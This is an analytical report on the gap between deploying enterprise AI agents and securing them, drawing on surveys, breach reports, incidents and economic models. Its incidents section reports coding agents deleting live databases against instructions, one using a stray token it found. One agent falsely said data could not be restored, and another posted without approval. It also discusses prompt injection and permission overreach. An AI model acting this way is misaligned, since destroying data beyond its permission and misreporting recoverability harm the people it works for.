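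Human review also catches less than its prominence in these figures suggests. In an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, agents asked participants to approve actions that went beyond the agents' task. Participants using ordinary human review approved 40 per cent of these requests, compared with 46 per cent in a more automated set-up and 67 per cent among people who had first written their own permission rules. This last group, however, saw only the requests that their rules had referred to them. Stopping for a person every five steps therefore makes an agent safer, but by much less than if the person always noticed such requests.

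### Containing an agent that someone has fooled

If software outside the model limits an agent's actions, the agent can do little harm even when the model fails to recognise an attack. Suppose an attacker uses a support ticket to trick the retailer's agent into emailing a list of customers to a stranger. With least privilege, the agent can't access the list and can email only the address on the ticket. Separation keeps the agent's server isolated from payroll and billing, logs let staff trace what the agent did, and backups let them restore anything it deleted.

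This is probably the strongest argument against the idea of an inevitable lag, because the tools are old and engineers understand them. It also lets a firm limit its losses without predicting how often attackers will fool next year's model, which nobody can do with confidence. If the payment software enforces a refund limit of £500 a day, an agent cannot pay out more than £3,500 in a week. Bradesco, a Brazilian bank, applies the idea before projects start. According to Markovic, its staff ask whether a use involves personal data, whether it runs live and whether a person must stay involved, and the combination of answers determines the controls.

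Containment works unevenly, though. Backups can restore deleted records but can't undo a leak, and logs help only after the fact. More importantly, an agent can do harm with just the access its task requires. The support agent must be able to read the customer's own record and write to her, so an attacker who has taken over her email account can ask for her home address and get it, and every permission check will pass. To prevent this, the firm would have to withhold some of the access that makes the agent useful. A coding agent may need to read a whole code base and run commands, so even careful limits leave it with a great deal of access.

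Firms may not be applying the controls, however. Most respondents to the survey Zorz describes agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat, but only a quarter chose an explicit list of permitted actions as one of their two main controls. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio, a company that sells network separation, attributes this to the difficulty of defining what a new agent should be able to do. He told Zorz that firms plan to tighten access once they understand the agent better, "but that day rarely comes".

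Commercial products don't make containment much easier. *How Agents Ask for Permission* reviews 21 research papers and open-source systems, along with five commercial agents. Researchers favour deterministic enforcement, in which fixed software rules give the same answer every time, over leaving the decision to a model. The review found this nearly absent from the commercial products. A firm can still impose fixed limits through the accounts it gives an agent, so the absence doesn't defeat the argument. But a customer who accepts the product as sold will often get weaker containment than engineers have in mind.

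### Cloud services, phones and the usual delay

The remaining argument is that security does lag behind deployment, but that this is normal for a new technology. Firms moved data to rented cloud servers, and staff read work email on their own phones, before security teams knew how to protect either. The controls eventually caught up, and the same could happen with agents.

| | Early popular product | First official guidance | Spread | Controls |
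|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud services | Amazon's storage service, 2006 | ENISA, the EU's cyber agency, 2009 | 19% of EU firms in 2014, 45% in 2023 (Eurostat) | International standard for cloud security, 2015 |
| Employees' phones | Apple's iPhone, 2007 | NIST, 2008 | 35% of US adults in 2011, 56% in 2013 (Pew) | Remote management of iPhones, 2010; fuller NIST guidance, 2013 |
| AI agents | Claude Code, 2025 | Six cyber agencies, May 2026 | 27% of work processes in 2025, 39% in 2026 (AvePoint) | NIST's control sets for agents still proposals in October 2026 |

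The columns on spread measure different things (owning a smartphone, for example, is not the same as using it for work), so only large differences mean much. The start dates are also debatable. Crowell's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) describes the agencies' guidance as the first from the "Five Eyes" allies specifically on agents. That guidance appeared about 14 months after Anthropic first released Claude Code, compared with more than three years for the cloud and about 16 months for the iPhone. But measured from the arrival of AutoGPT, an experimental agent that hobbyists took up in spring 2023, the wait was about three years.

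By this comparison, governments have not been unusually slow, but firms are adopting agents faster than they adopted the cloud. When ENISA wrote about cloud risks in 2009, most firms had yet to move anything important to the cloud. Eight years after Amazon launched its cloud service, fewer than one in five EU firms was buying cloud services, so the rest had time to learn from the mistakes of a few early users. Phones are a closer match, because staff brought them to work without waiting for approval, and tools for managing them remotely arrived while ownership was still rising. Agents seem to be spreading at least as fast as phones did, and official guidance seems to have arrived at about the same point, though detailed controls are still to come.

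Suppliers have also reacted quickly. After the OpenClaw warnings, The Information reported that Nvidia and Perplexity were preparing versions for companies, and that a start-up, Genspark, was selling one that runs on a separate cloud computer, so that bad code would damage that machine instead of the employee's laptop. AvePoint cites a World Economic Forum finding that the share of organisations assessing the security of AI tools before deployment rose from 37 to 64 per cent. That is a large improvement, but the number of tools has also grown. If every firm had the same number of AI tools, and that number rose by more than three-quarters over the period, more tools would be unassessed at the end than at the start.

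Agents may not follow the older pattern, for two reasons. Suppliers could fix many of the weaknesses in clouds and phones by changing a setting. Amazon, for example, began blocking public access to new storage by default in 2023, after customers had accidentally exposed files for years. No such setting exists for prompt injection, so the gap can close only if each firm arranges its own containment. Agents are also changing while firms learn to secure them, so controls designed for a five-step assistant may not suit the agent that replaces it a year later. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest uninterrupted runs of Claude Code (the top 0.1 per cent) went from under 25 minutes to over 45.

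The precedents are also a biased sample, since people tend to remember the gaps that closed. *OpenClaw proved high-agency AI works* (Sergey, 2026) gives a less reassuring parallel, the ChatGPT bans of three years earlier, which employees got around through intermediary services. Even when a gap does close, that does little for the firms that suffered losses in the meantime.

### Whether AI helps the defenders keep up

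Agent security might still catch up faster than cloud or phone security did, because security teams can use agents to do some of the work. They can have an agent read logs, search for unregistered agents and compare permissions with actual use.

Defenders have been cautious so far. *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool* (Palmer, 2026) reports a survey by the threat-intelligence company Flashpoint, in which 25 per cent of security teams were using agents for defence, 20 per cent were running closed pilots, 35 per cent were considering adoption within two years, and 20 per cent had no plans. The teams that use or test agents have them retrieve information and rank alerts, and sometimes block suspicious addresses. One respondent said, "An agent that's confidently wrong is worse than one that's slow." Much higher figures, such as the 77 per cent in Darktrace's *The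 State of AI Cybersecurity 2026*, cover any security product that uses generative AI, which could be just a chatbot that summarises alerts.

This caution supports the view that security staff practise restraint, since they apply it to their own tools. It also means that business teams may be getting faster while the people checking their work are not.

Larger security budgets may change that. For *The New Security Agenda*, Zhang and Colby (2026) surveyed 100 security chiefs on behalf of the venture capital firm a16z. Of these, 87 per cent expected security spending to rise, nearly half expected to add staff in 2027, and only 4 per cent expected cuts. Their seven most common priorities for 2027 all involve AI. But SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Drives Cybersecurity Investment as Security Budgets Remain Nearly Flat* (2026) reports that budgets barely grew in 2026 and that AI was the leading driver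 of new spending. If so, some of the money for AI has to come out of other security work.

Faster defence also creates work. Zhang and Colby note that researchers using AI recently helped to find critical flaws that had gone unnoticed for more than a decade in PHP, the software behind roughly 70 per cent of websites. Finding them was good for everyone in the long run, but companies had to rush to install the fixes before attackers exploited the flaws. Every defensive agent must also be secured, and it typically has unusually wide access to logs and systems.

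Security chiefs in the a16z survey most often ranked automating their operations centres, where staff sort and investigate alerts, as their first priority, although some put securing their own AI deployments first. This automation should help a team notice a misbehaving agent sooner, but it helps less with the slow work of deciding what access each agent needs. Software can show that the support agent has not opened a billing record in three months, but someone still has to ask the head of support whether she will give up that access, and she may well say she is about to need it.

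## What surveys, breach reports and incidents show

In April 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that provides training and research for security staff, published two surveys five days apart. In the first, *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), 47 per cent of respondents reported a security incident involving an AI agent in the past year. In the second, *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026), 65 per cent reported an agent-related incident. The first survey ran in September and November 2025 and the second in January 2026, so they cover much of the same period. If the samples (445 and 418 people) were random, chance would usually move each figure by no more than about five points, so most of the 18-point difference probably comes from who answered and what they counted as an incident.

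### The main surveys of 2026

Most of the sponsors sell something that would help with the problem they ask about. Zenity and Token Security, which sell security software for agents, each paid for one of the alliance's surveys and helped write the questions. Aembit commissioned a third, on how firms identify their agents, and Security Point Break's *AI Agent Overload* summarises it. Okta, which sells identity software, published two surveys of its own, *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026) and *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026). The most alarming figure, 88 per cent, comes from Gravitee (2026), which sells software for managing agents. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) reports a survey for the security company Cequence, and TechInformed reports one for Check Point, another security company.

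A few sponsors have looser ties to agent security. The software company OpenText paid for Ponemon Institute's *Managing Risks and Optimizing the Value of AI, GenAI & Agentic AI* (2026). *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (Palmer, 2026) describes a survey of IT operations staff and engineers by Splunk, Cisco's monitoring business. Deloitte, which sells advice, surveyed business and IT leaders for *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026). A commercial motive affects which questions a sponsor asks and which answers it puts in the headline, though it doesn't make a figure false.

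In the table, quotation marks show a question's published wording, and the other entries paraphrase it.

| Sponsor | Respondents and date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zenity (Cloud Security Alliance) | 445 IT and security staff, September and November 2025 | Security incident involving an agent in the past year | 47% |
| Token Security (Cloud Security Alliance) | 418 IT and security staff, January 2026 | Agent-related incident in the past 12 months | 65% |
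| Gravitee | 750 technology leaders, December 2025 | Experienced or suspected an agent-related security or data privacy incident in the past 12 months | 88% |
| Okta | 292 executives, March 2026 | "any AI-related security issues or close calls" in the past 12 months | 58% |
| Check Point (TechInformed) | 1,042 IT and security staff, early 2026 | AI-related security incident | 54% confirmed, 24% suspected |
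| Cequence (SecureWorld) | 202 IT and security leaders, published August 2026 | An agent acted outside its intended scope | 29% with harm, 36% near miss |
| Aembit (Security Point Break) | 228 IT and security staff, January 2026 | Can the firm tell agents' actions from people's? | 68% cannot do so very clearly |
| Okta | 306 security executives, June 2026 | Can they identify all the agents in their environment? | 47% confident |
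| OpenText (Ponemon Institute) | 1,878 IT and security staff, November 2025 | "tools or processes in place" to investigate and respond to AI-assisted threats | 50% yes |
| Splunk (Palmer) | 2,050 IT operations staff and engineers, published October 2026 | Clear ownership of AI monitoring | 38% lack it |
| Deloitte | 3,235 business and IT leaders, August and September 2025 | A mature model for governing agents | About 20% have one |

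None of these samples supports a claim about firms in general. Ponemon approached 56,779 people and kept 1,878 responses, a response rate of 3.3 per cent, and it warns that people who did not respond may hold different views. A security manager who has just dealt with a runaway agent has more reason than most to fill in a questionnaire about agents. But the firms with the worst problems may have nobody who knows enough to answer.

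The surveys also disagree on what an agent is. In *The State of AI Agent Security 2026*, by the security company NeuralTrust, 19 per cent of respondents in August and September 2025 used agents for internal work. In November, Ponemon found that 38 per cent of organisations had adopted them. Docker's *What's Holding Back AI Agents* reports that 60 per cent had agents in production, and in March 2026, 92 per cent of executives surveyed by Okta reported moderate or widespread use. Adoption was rising, but Okta also gave Microsoft Copilot and GitHub Copilot as examples of agents, and many people use those products only to get suggestions. The alliance's *Enterprises Are in Time-to-Trust Phase* says that its own counts of agents reflect confusion about the definition.

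### How a firm joins the 88 per cent

Gravitee's respondents could answer yes if their firm had experienced or merely suspected a security or data privacy incident. Gravitee's examples include agents that exposed confidential data or deleted databases, but also agents that "acted on outdated or incomplete information". If the retailer's support agent had quoted last year's refund rule to a customer, a respondent could fairly have said yes.

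These qualifications soon disappeared. OODA Loop's *Most enterprises can't stop stage-three AI agent threats, VentureBeat survey finds* reproduces a passage saying that 88 per cent "reported AI agent security incidents". (The same passage gives Gravitee's sample as 919 executives and practitioners, whereas Gravitee's press releases describe 750 technology leaders.) By March, Gravitee itself was announcing in *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms* (2026) that over 80 per cent of firms in every major industry were reporting "AI-related security breaches and data leaks", though the answer managers ticked in December also covered suspected incidents.

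Other surveys break down their totals, which shows how much the wording could matter. *The Agent Security Gap*, a VentureBeat survey of 107 firms, has a headline figure of 54 per cent, made up of 18 per cent with a confirmed incident and 36 per cent with a near miss. Cequence's 65 per cent consists of 29 per cent with measurable harm and 36 per cent with a near miss. Check Point's 78 per cent consists of 54 per cent with a confirmed incident and 24 per cent with a suspected one.

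If Gravitee's 88 per cent divided in the same proportions, about 29 per cent of its firms would have had a confirmed incident using VentureBeat's split, 39 per cent using Cequence's and 61 per cent using Check Point's. This is only an illustration, since a near miss (something happened, but someone caught it in time) is not the same as a suspicion (perhaps nothing happened). But the same replies could support a headline of "three in ten" or "nine in ten", depending on whether it counts only confirmed incidents.

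In the UK government's *Cyber Security Breaches Survey* (2025), which used a random sample of businesses, 74 per cent of those with 250 or more employees had identified a cyber breach or attack of any kind in the past year, including phishing emails. Gravitee's respondents also worked at firms with at least 250 employees, a third of them in the UK. Taken literally, the results mean that a larger share of large firms had trouble with their agents than identified any cyber breach or attack, even a phishing email. Both results can be true, since an agent's own mistake isn't a cyberattack, but then Gravitee's 88 per cent must include many mistakes that no security team would have called a breach.

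Zenity's chief executive, Ben Kliger, overstated a result from the first alliance survey, in which 53 per cent of organisations had seen agents exceed their permissions and 8 per cent said their agents never did. Kliger described such violations as "routine for 9 in 10 organizations", which counts every organisation that did not answer "never" as having a routine problem. The remaining 39 per cent may not have known whether their agents had exceeded their permissions, as only 16 per cent of organisations were highly confident that they could detect threats specific to agents.

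Check Point's total has a different weakness, which is that it covers anything "AI-related". Its most common entries were unauthorised use of AI (41 per cent) and attackers' use of AI-generated content such as deepfakes (37 per cent). A firm could report an attack using such content without running any AI of its own.

Token Security and Cequence both found that 65 per cent of firms had had an incident, but Cequence's figure includes near misses. Every firm with an incident in the Token survey reported material business impact, whereas more than half of Cequence's 65 per cent had only a near miss. In the surveys that separate harm from near misses, 18 and 29 per cent of firms reported harm. Those figures are probably a better guide than the headline ones to how often agents cause real trouble at firms that answer such surveys. Even 18 per cent would be a lot for a technology that most of these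 firms have used for less than two years.

### Confident executives and less confident staff

Okta found that 90 per cent of executives were confident in their visibility into AI tools, while 52 per cent of the office workers it surveyed had used such tools without approval. Okta calls the executives overconfident. They may be, but the two results are compatible, because executives with good monitoring software could see the unapproved use. The share of workers who had used unapproved tools also varied widely by country. It was 67 per cent in the US, 32 per cent in Germany and 31 per cent in France.

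Okta's survey of security executives three months later is more telling, because finding agents is their job. Only 47 per cent were confident that they could identify all the agents in their environment, and fewer than 30 per cent strongly agreed that they could. The fall from 90 to 47 per cent cannot be attributed to job title alone, because identifying all agents is a higher bar than having visibility into AI tools, and the mix of countries differed.

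In Ponemon's survey, 65 per cent of "C-level" respondents said their organisation had tools or processes to investigate AI-assisted threats, including data leaks and prompt injection, compared with 35 per cent of staff and technicians. Ponemon counts anyone from supervisor upwards as "C-level", and only about one in nine of that group was an executive or vice-president. It also did not pair managers with their own staff, so the two groups may partly be describing different firms. The gap is still striking, since supervisors are close enough to the work that one would expect them to know which tools exist.

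Security Management's *From Data Theft to Security Control Doubts* misreports another Ponemon figure, that 43 per cent of respondents said their organisation lacked proper controls for agents. Ponemon asked only the 19 per cent of respondents whose organisations had no plans to adopt agents, and it asked for their two main reasons for not adopting them. Those who cited a lack of controls were therefore about 8 per cent of the full sample.

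In Cequence's survey, 94 per cent of leaders were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33 per cent said their agents get least-privilege access scoped to the task. The 94 per cent combines 48.5 per cent who were "very confident" with 45.5 per cent who were only "somewhat confident", so it is fairer to compare 48.5 with 33. Even then, a good number of leaders were very sure of something their own account of their access rules contradicts. Cequence's security chief, Randolph Barr, thinks such confidence mostly reflects whether people followed a procedure.

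In the Token survey, 68 per cent reported high confidence in their visibility into agents, while 82 per cent had in the past year discovered agents they did not know about. The alliance treats this as a contradiction, but a firm could have searched properly for the first time, found and registered unknown agents, and become more confident for good reason. However, 41 per cent had made such discoveries more than once, which suggests that many firms hadn't solved the problem after the first search.

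Security staff disagree about how well their organisations can establish what normal agent behaviour looks like. In a survey for the company Abnormal AI, nearly half chose "not at all effective" and about two in five chose "very" or "extremely effective" (Pogorelec, 2026, *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior*). This split may mean that some firms are well ahead, or that people whose agents do simple and repetitive work find the question easy.

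### Firms that delay agents and still give them broad access

Some survey results also suggest that security is holding agents back. In Okta's *AI agent security is now a priority for enterprise buyers* (2026), 69 per cent of 150 decision-makers said security concerns were slowing adoption. Salt Security's *As AI Agents Outpace Security, Most Organizations Face an Unsecured API Surge* (2026) reports that almost half of organisations had delayed AI deployments over the security of APIs, the interfaces programs use to call one another. The Token survey found that only 13 per cent of firms ran fully autonomous agents, while 53 per cent let agents act alone on low-risk tasks but required human review for riskier ones.

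Cequence asked the same 202 people about delay and about access, so its results can help test whether delay is a sign of good control. A security or governance review had delayed or stopped a deployment at 67.8 per cent of firms, and 67.3 per cent gave agents more access than their tasks required or had no consistent process. Those shares add up to 135 per cent, so at least 35 per cent of firms had delayed or stopped a deployment and still had excessive agent access or no consistent process.

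This weakens the claim that slow firms are safe. A review may block an agent with an obviously dangerous purpose, then approve the next one with all the permissions of the employee who built it. It may also check access only once. In the same survey, 34 per cent of organisations checked an agent's authorisation when it tried to act, while the others relied on periodic reviews or on permissions set earlier.

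### What IBM and Verizon found in breached firms

Breach reports have an advantage over opinion surveys because they start from events that happened. IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) announces the best-known breach report, which Ponemon researched and IBM sponsored. The report covers 602 organisations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. The headline is about attackers who used AI, mostly for deepfakes and malware, so it has little to do with firms' own agents. IBM also sells security products, though its annual study is much older than the market for securing agents.

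More than 20 per cent of these organisations reported a breach targeting AI models or applications. The law blog Alston Privacy gives the figure as 21 per cent, up from 13 per cent a year earlier, and the earlier figure matches IBM's *13% Of Organizations Reported Breaches Of AI Models Or Applications* (2025). The reported rise is therefore correct, and with about 600 firms in each year, it is unlikely to be due to sampling chance. But every firm in both samples had been breached, so the share among all firms must be lower than 21 per cent. AI adoption also grew. If about 60 per cent more firms had AI systems worth attacking in the second year, the risk to each firm that used AI would not have changed.

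The causes were mostly familiar, with compromised interfaces, applications or plug-ins accounting for 27 per cent of these breaches and badly configured cloud systems for another 27 per cent. Prompt injection incidents were among the most expensive, averaging $5.89 million, compared with $4.99 million for breaches in general, according to IBM's *AI-powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026).

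IBM also reports that 92 per cent of organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls for AI, and that only 40 per cent of all organisations studied used access controls on AI models and data. Taken at face value, these figures imply that about 32 per cent of organisations without controls had an AI-related breach, against 4 per cent of those with them. The true difference is probably smaller, because the two figures may come from different questions and people tend to judge their controls inadequate after a breach. But even if hindsight explains half of the difference, access controls would still look like a good investment.

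The reported fall in the share of firms that require IT approval before deploying AI, from 45 to 38 per cent, is less certain. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) gives both figures, but according to the software company BigID, the 2025 figure covered only organisations that already had an AI governance policy, which made up 37 per cent of the sample. On that basis, about 17 per cent of all the firms required approval in 2025. If IBM counted the same way in 2026, when 32 per cent had a policy, the share fell to about 12 per cent. If the 38 per cent covers every firm, the share more than doubled.

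A real fall seems more likely, because ComplexDiscovery's *Policy Without Control* (2026) reports that adoption dropped for five of the six governance controls IBM measured in both years. It also reports that incidents involving shadow AI rose from 20 to 43 per cent of the sample. Some of that rise may come from firms getting better at recognising shadow AI, a term few managers would have used two years earlier.

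Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that attackers got in through software flaws in 31 per cent of breaches, and that third parties such as suppliers were involved in 48 per cent (the categories overlap). These are old problems, and a firm that worried only about agents would miss most of the ways companies lose data. Verizon also found that employees' use of unapproved AI had tripled to 45 per cent. The report uses 2025 data, so it largely predates the rapid adoption of agents in 2026.

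Records taken directly from software don't depend on what managers remember or admit. *2026 State of AI Security* (Woo, 2026) uses data that the security company Orca collected in spring 2026 from the cloud systems of more than 1,200 organisations. Woo concludes that AI adoption has outpaced security "in practically every dimension measured". Orca sells cloud security and can only observe organisations that use its platform. But those organisations have at least bought a tool for finding such weaknesses, so others may well be less secure.

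### Five incidents

Apart from the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, few cases at ordinary companies are public, but they are much more specific than the surveys.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with a Replit coding agent that could change both the code and the live database. Although Lemkin had told it to change nothing during a freeze, the agent deleted the database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. Lemkin discovered the loss himself and restored the data, despite the agent's output saying that he could not. He had been complaining in public for days that the agent ignored instructions and invented data, so a customer had given warning before the deletion. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate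 test databases from live ones, a precaution software teams had taken for decades.

PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, had a worse experience in April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, said that a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 hit a credentials problem while working on a test system. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the live database and the backups that Railway kept in the same volume. Crane's team had created the token to manage web addresses and did not realise that it could delete data. PocketOS staff had to rebuild bookings by hand from payment records and emails before Railway recovered the data. Nobody seems to have warned about that token, but Lemkin's case was nine months old and widely known, and the agent's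 written rules already prohibited destructive commands.

The Financial Times reported that in December 2025 engineers at Amazon's AWS let Kiro, the company's own coding agent, make changes to a live system, and that it chose to delete and rebuild the environment. A service that customers use to examine their spending was down for 13 hours in one region. Amazon blamed user error, because the engineer had broader permissions than intended, and then required a colleague's review for access to live systems. AWS employees told the newspaper that outages like this were foreseeable. It isn't publicly clear who first noticed this one. Amazon's explanation is fair, because a person with the same permissions could have done the same damage, but it amounts to admitting that the company gave an agent more access than it intended.

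The largest of the losses did not depend on a mistake by a model. Drift, a chat agent sold by Salesloft, talks to visitors on a company's website and records them in the company's customer database, which it accesses with long-lived tokens. Over about ten days in August 2025, attackers used stolen Drift tokens to copy customer records from the Salesforce databases of more than 700 organisations, by Google's estimate, and searched the records for passwords and keys. Many victims learned of the theft from Salesloft, Salesforce or Google rather than from their own monitoring. Security staff had long known that such tokens are dangerous, but no specific warning about Drift's tokens seems to have become public beforehand. The attackers also targeted Okta but failed because its database accepted connections only from approved network addresses.

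TechVerda's *Enterprises Are Blind to Stage Three Threats* (2026) refers to "a rogue AI agent at Meta exposing sensitive data". The Information's account from March 2026 is less dramatic. An engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's question on an internal forum, and the agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval. The colleague followed the advice, which was wrong, and for about two hours staff could see company and user data that they had no permission to see. The agent needed only the ability to post on the forum, not access to the data. Meta treated it as a serious incident but said that nobody had mishandled user data. The public accounts do not make clear who first noticed the problem or whether anyone had warned of it earlier.

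An ordinary precaution would have prevented or limited four of these losses: a separate live database, a token that could only do one job, a second person's approval, or a restriction on where a token worked. The exception is Meta, where tighter limits on the agent would have kept it from posting but could not have stopped the engineer from passing on the same bad advice. No one has reported prompt injection in any of the five cases. That is weak evidence that it is rare, because a deleted database is obvious within minutes, while an agent sending out a customer's address may go unnoticed. Public cases also lean towards those that angry founders wrote about.

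### Which kinds of lag the evidence supports

The evidence is strongest that firms have agents they don't know about. Most firms in the Token survey had found such agents, fewer than half of the security executives Okta surveyed were confident they could identify all their agents, and 47 per cent of Cequence's respondents could not reliably list theirs. These surveys had different sponsors and asked different questions. All the sponsors would benefit from such a result, but Verizon has much less to gain, and its figure on unapproved AI supports the same conclusion.

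The evidence that organisations are not applying controls is nearly as strong. It rests on what respondents say they do, which is harder to exaggerate than a report of an "incident". In Aembit's survey, 43 per cent of organisations ran agents through shared or generic accounts, and 31 per cent said agents sometimes operated under an employee's identity. Few respondents have a motive to invent such embarrassing answers. IBM's findings on access controls and four of the five incidents also fit this explanation.

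Damage caused by controls that don't yet exist is harder to find in this evidence, although laboratory tests show that nobody can yet make a model immune to planted instructions. IBM's report lists prompt injection as an expensive kind of attack, but the most common causes of breaches involving AI were weaknesses that firms already knew how to fix. For now, the lack of a complete defence seems to explain a small part of the recorded damage, but it could explain more of the unrecorded damage, since few firms trust their ability to detect attacks on agents.

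The evidence does not prove that losses from AI agents are rising. Okta's survey of executives and Gravitee's survey of technology leaders each covered a single year, so their figures cannot show a rise. IBM's count of AI-related breaches rose, but without knowing how many agents and AI applications the firms ran, nobody can tell whether each had become more dangerous. The average cost of a breach rose by 12 per cent, to $4.99 million, but that figure covers breaches of every kind.

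The same difficulty affects the claim that the gap is widening, because most of these surveys took only one measurement. If a firm properly restricts a third of its agents, that share could have risen from a tenth or fallen from a half. Okta reports progress, but its figures come from different questions. In 2026, 53 per cent of executives said their organisation had an established strategy for deploying AI, whereas the year before only 10 per cent had a well-developed strategy for managing the identities of software and agents. A strategy is also easier to write than to apply. IBM's two years of data suggest a widening gap, since controls fell while AI-related breaches rose, but its sample contains only firms that had already been breached, which probably manage their security worse than most.

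## Why a firm may deploy agents before it can secure them

Many firms do not apply known protections, perhaps out of carelessness. A careful firm might make the same choice, because security costs money and waiting means forgoing the savings an agent would have brought. To separate these explanations, it helps to ignore office politics and treat the firm as a single decision-maker that weighs its gains against its losses. Early deployment may benefit such a firm because the gains really do exceed the losses, or only because other people bear part of the losses.

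### How much security is worth buying

The standard starting point for working out how much a firm should spend on security is the model in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002). A firm holds information, such as a customer list, and expects to lose a certain amount from breaches if it does nothing more to protect that information. Each extra pound spent on security lowers the chance of a breach, but by less than the pound before. The firm should stop spending when the next pound would reduce its expected loss by less than a pound.

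Gordon and Loeb show that, under two broad classes of assumption about how fast spending reduces risk, a firm should spend no more than 37 per cent of its expected loss on security. If the retailer expected breaches through its support agent to cost £100,000 a year, it should spend at most £37,000 on preventing them and accept the remaining risk. Other assumptions can justify spending nearly the whole expected loss, but in general a sensible firm stops well short of perfect security.

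Gordon and Loeb also show that protecting extremely vulnerable information may cost too much to be worth doing at all. This could apply to prompt injection, since a firm that can't make its AI model immune may reasonably spend little on trying. The firm could still keep the information away from the agent, but Gordon and Loeb's analysis doesn't cover that option because it takes the firm's exposure as given.

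Their firm also bears the whole loss. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist, had already argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* that this is often untrue. Many people regard that paper as the start of security economics (Anderson dates it to December 2001 in *Security Economics*). It compares how countries handled fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove her wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud, although they spent less on security.

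Anderson expects trouble wherever the party who could protect a system is not the one who suffers when it fails. This is often the case with agents. If the retailer's agent sends a customer's address to a stranger, the customer bears much of the harm. Similarly, the theft of Drift's tokens exposed the records of companies that had bought the product.

### Choosing deployment and security together

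Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, extends Gordon and Loeb's approach by letting the firm choose how widely to deploy AI as well as how much to spend on defending it. The model has five quantities:

- α is the amount of deployment.
- d is spending on security.
- θ is the capability of the AI.
- μ is the firm's readiness to use AI, for example through well-organised processes.
- λ is the size of the loss if a breach occurs, which depends on how well the firm can contain one.

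The firm's profit is

(θ + μ)α − α²/2 − λθα²/(α + d) − d

The first term is the value of deployment, and the second is the cost of reorganising work, which grows faster than deployment. The third is the expected loss, which is the probability of a breach, α/(α + d), times the damage, λθα. The last is the cost of security. Choi assumes that damage rises with capability because firms give more capable AI more access and their controls are too immature to prevent this.

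To find the best level of security, hold deployment fixed. One more unit of spending reduces the expected loss by λθα²/(α + d)², so the firm should keep spending until this falls to 1. That happens when α + d = α√(λθ), which gives

d = α(√(λθ) − 1)

This holds when λθ is at least 1. Below that, the firm does best to spend nothing on security specific to AI. With the best level of spending, the probability of a breach is 1/√(λθ), whatever the amount of deployment, because the firm increases its defences in proportion. The expected loss is α√(λθ), so losses and security spending together cost α(2√(λθ) − 1). Subtracting this from the value of deployment leaves a profit of (θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ))α − α²/2, which is highest when

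α = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)

Choi's paper gives the same two formulas. The table below applies them with λ = 4 and μ = 6, numbers chosen for easy arithmetic and not estimates of any real firm.

| Capability (θ) | Deployment if there were no risk (θ + μ) | Best deployment (α) | Security spending (d) | Breach probability | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 1/2 | 8 |
| 4 | 10 | 3 | 9 | 1/4 | 4.5 |
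| 9 | 15 | 4 | 20 | 1/6 | 8 |

When capability rises from 1 to 4, the firm deploys less, because each unit of deployment is worth 3 more but losses and security together cost 4 more. Choi calls this fall the deployment paradox. It occurs only if λ is above 1, and it lasts until θ reaches λ. When capability rises from 4 to 9, the value rises by 5 and the cost again by 4, so deployment recovers. Profit also falls and then recovers, so a firm with the oldest AI in the table would do best to keep it until the firm could buy one with a capability above 9.

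In the middle row, the firm accepts a one-in-four chance of a breach after spending on security three times what the first row's per-unit terms would require. It has deployed its agents before it could make them safe, but it has made no mistake, because more security would cost more than it saved. The probability covers only the extra exposure that AI creates, not the firm's other systems.

The paradox depends on firms giving agents more access as they become more capable. If the firm moved from a capability of 1 to 4 but kept its agents' access the same, damage would not grow with capability, and the best deployment would rise from 4 to 7 instead of falling to 3. This assumes that the better AI is just as valuable with the old access, which is doubtful for work such as answering tickets. Choi also acknowledges that no dataset records how much authority firms give AI as it becomes more capable,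 so nobody has yet directly tested the assumption that access grows with capability.

A firm in this position would gain from reducing λ, for example by separating its systems so that a breach cannot spread. Choi treats λ as fixed in the short run because firms build such protections over years. In an extension of the model, each further reduction costs more than the last, and if the costs are high enough, the firm rationally stops while λ is still large. Choi calls the remaining gap "rational security debt". This could explain why well-run firms leave controls unapplied, though a badly run firm could easily use it as an excuse.

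### When other people bear most of the loss

Now suppose a breach does the same total damage as before (λ = 4), but the firm bears only a quarter of it, and customers and business partners bear the rest. The firm therefore uses λ = 1 in its own calculation. The next table illustrates this case with θ = 4 and μ = 6.

| | Firm bears all of the loss | Firm bears a quarter of the loss |
|---|---|---|
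| Deployment | 3 | 7 |
| Security spending | 9 | 7 |
| Breach probability | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Expected loss to everyone | 12 | 56 |
| Firm's profit | 4.5 | 24.5 |
| Firm's profit minus losses to others | 4.5 | −17.5 |

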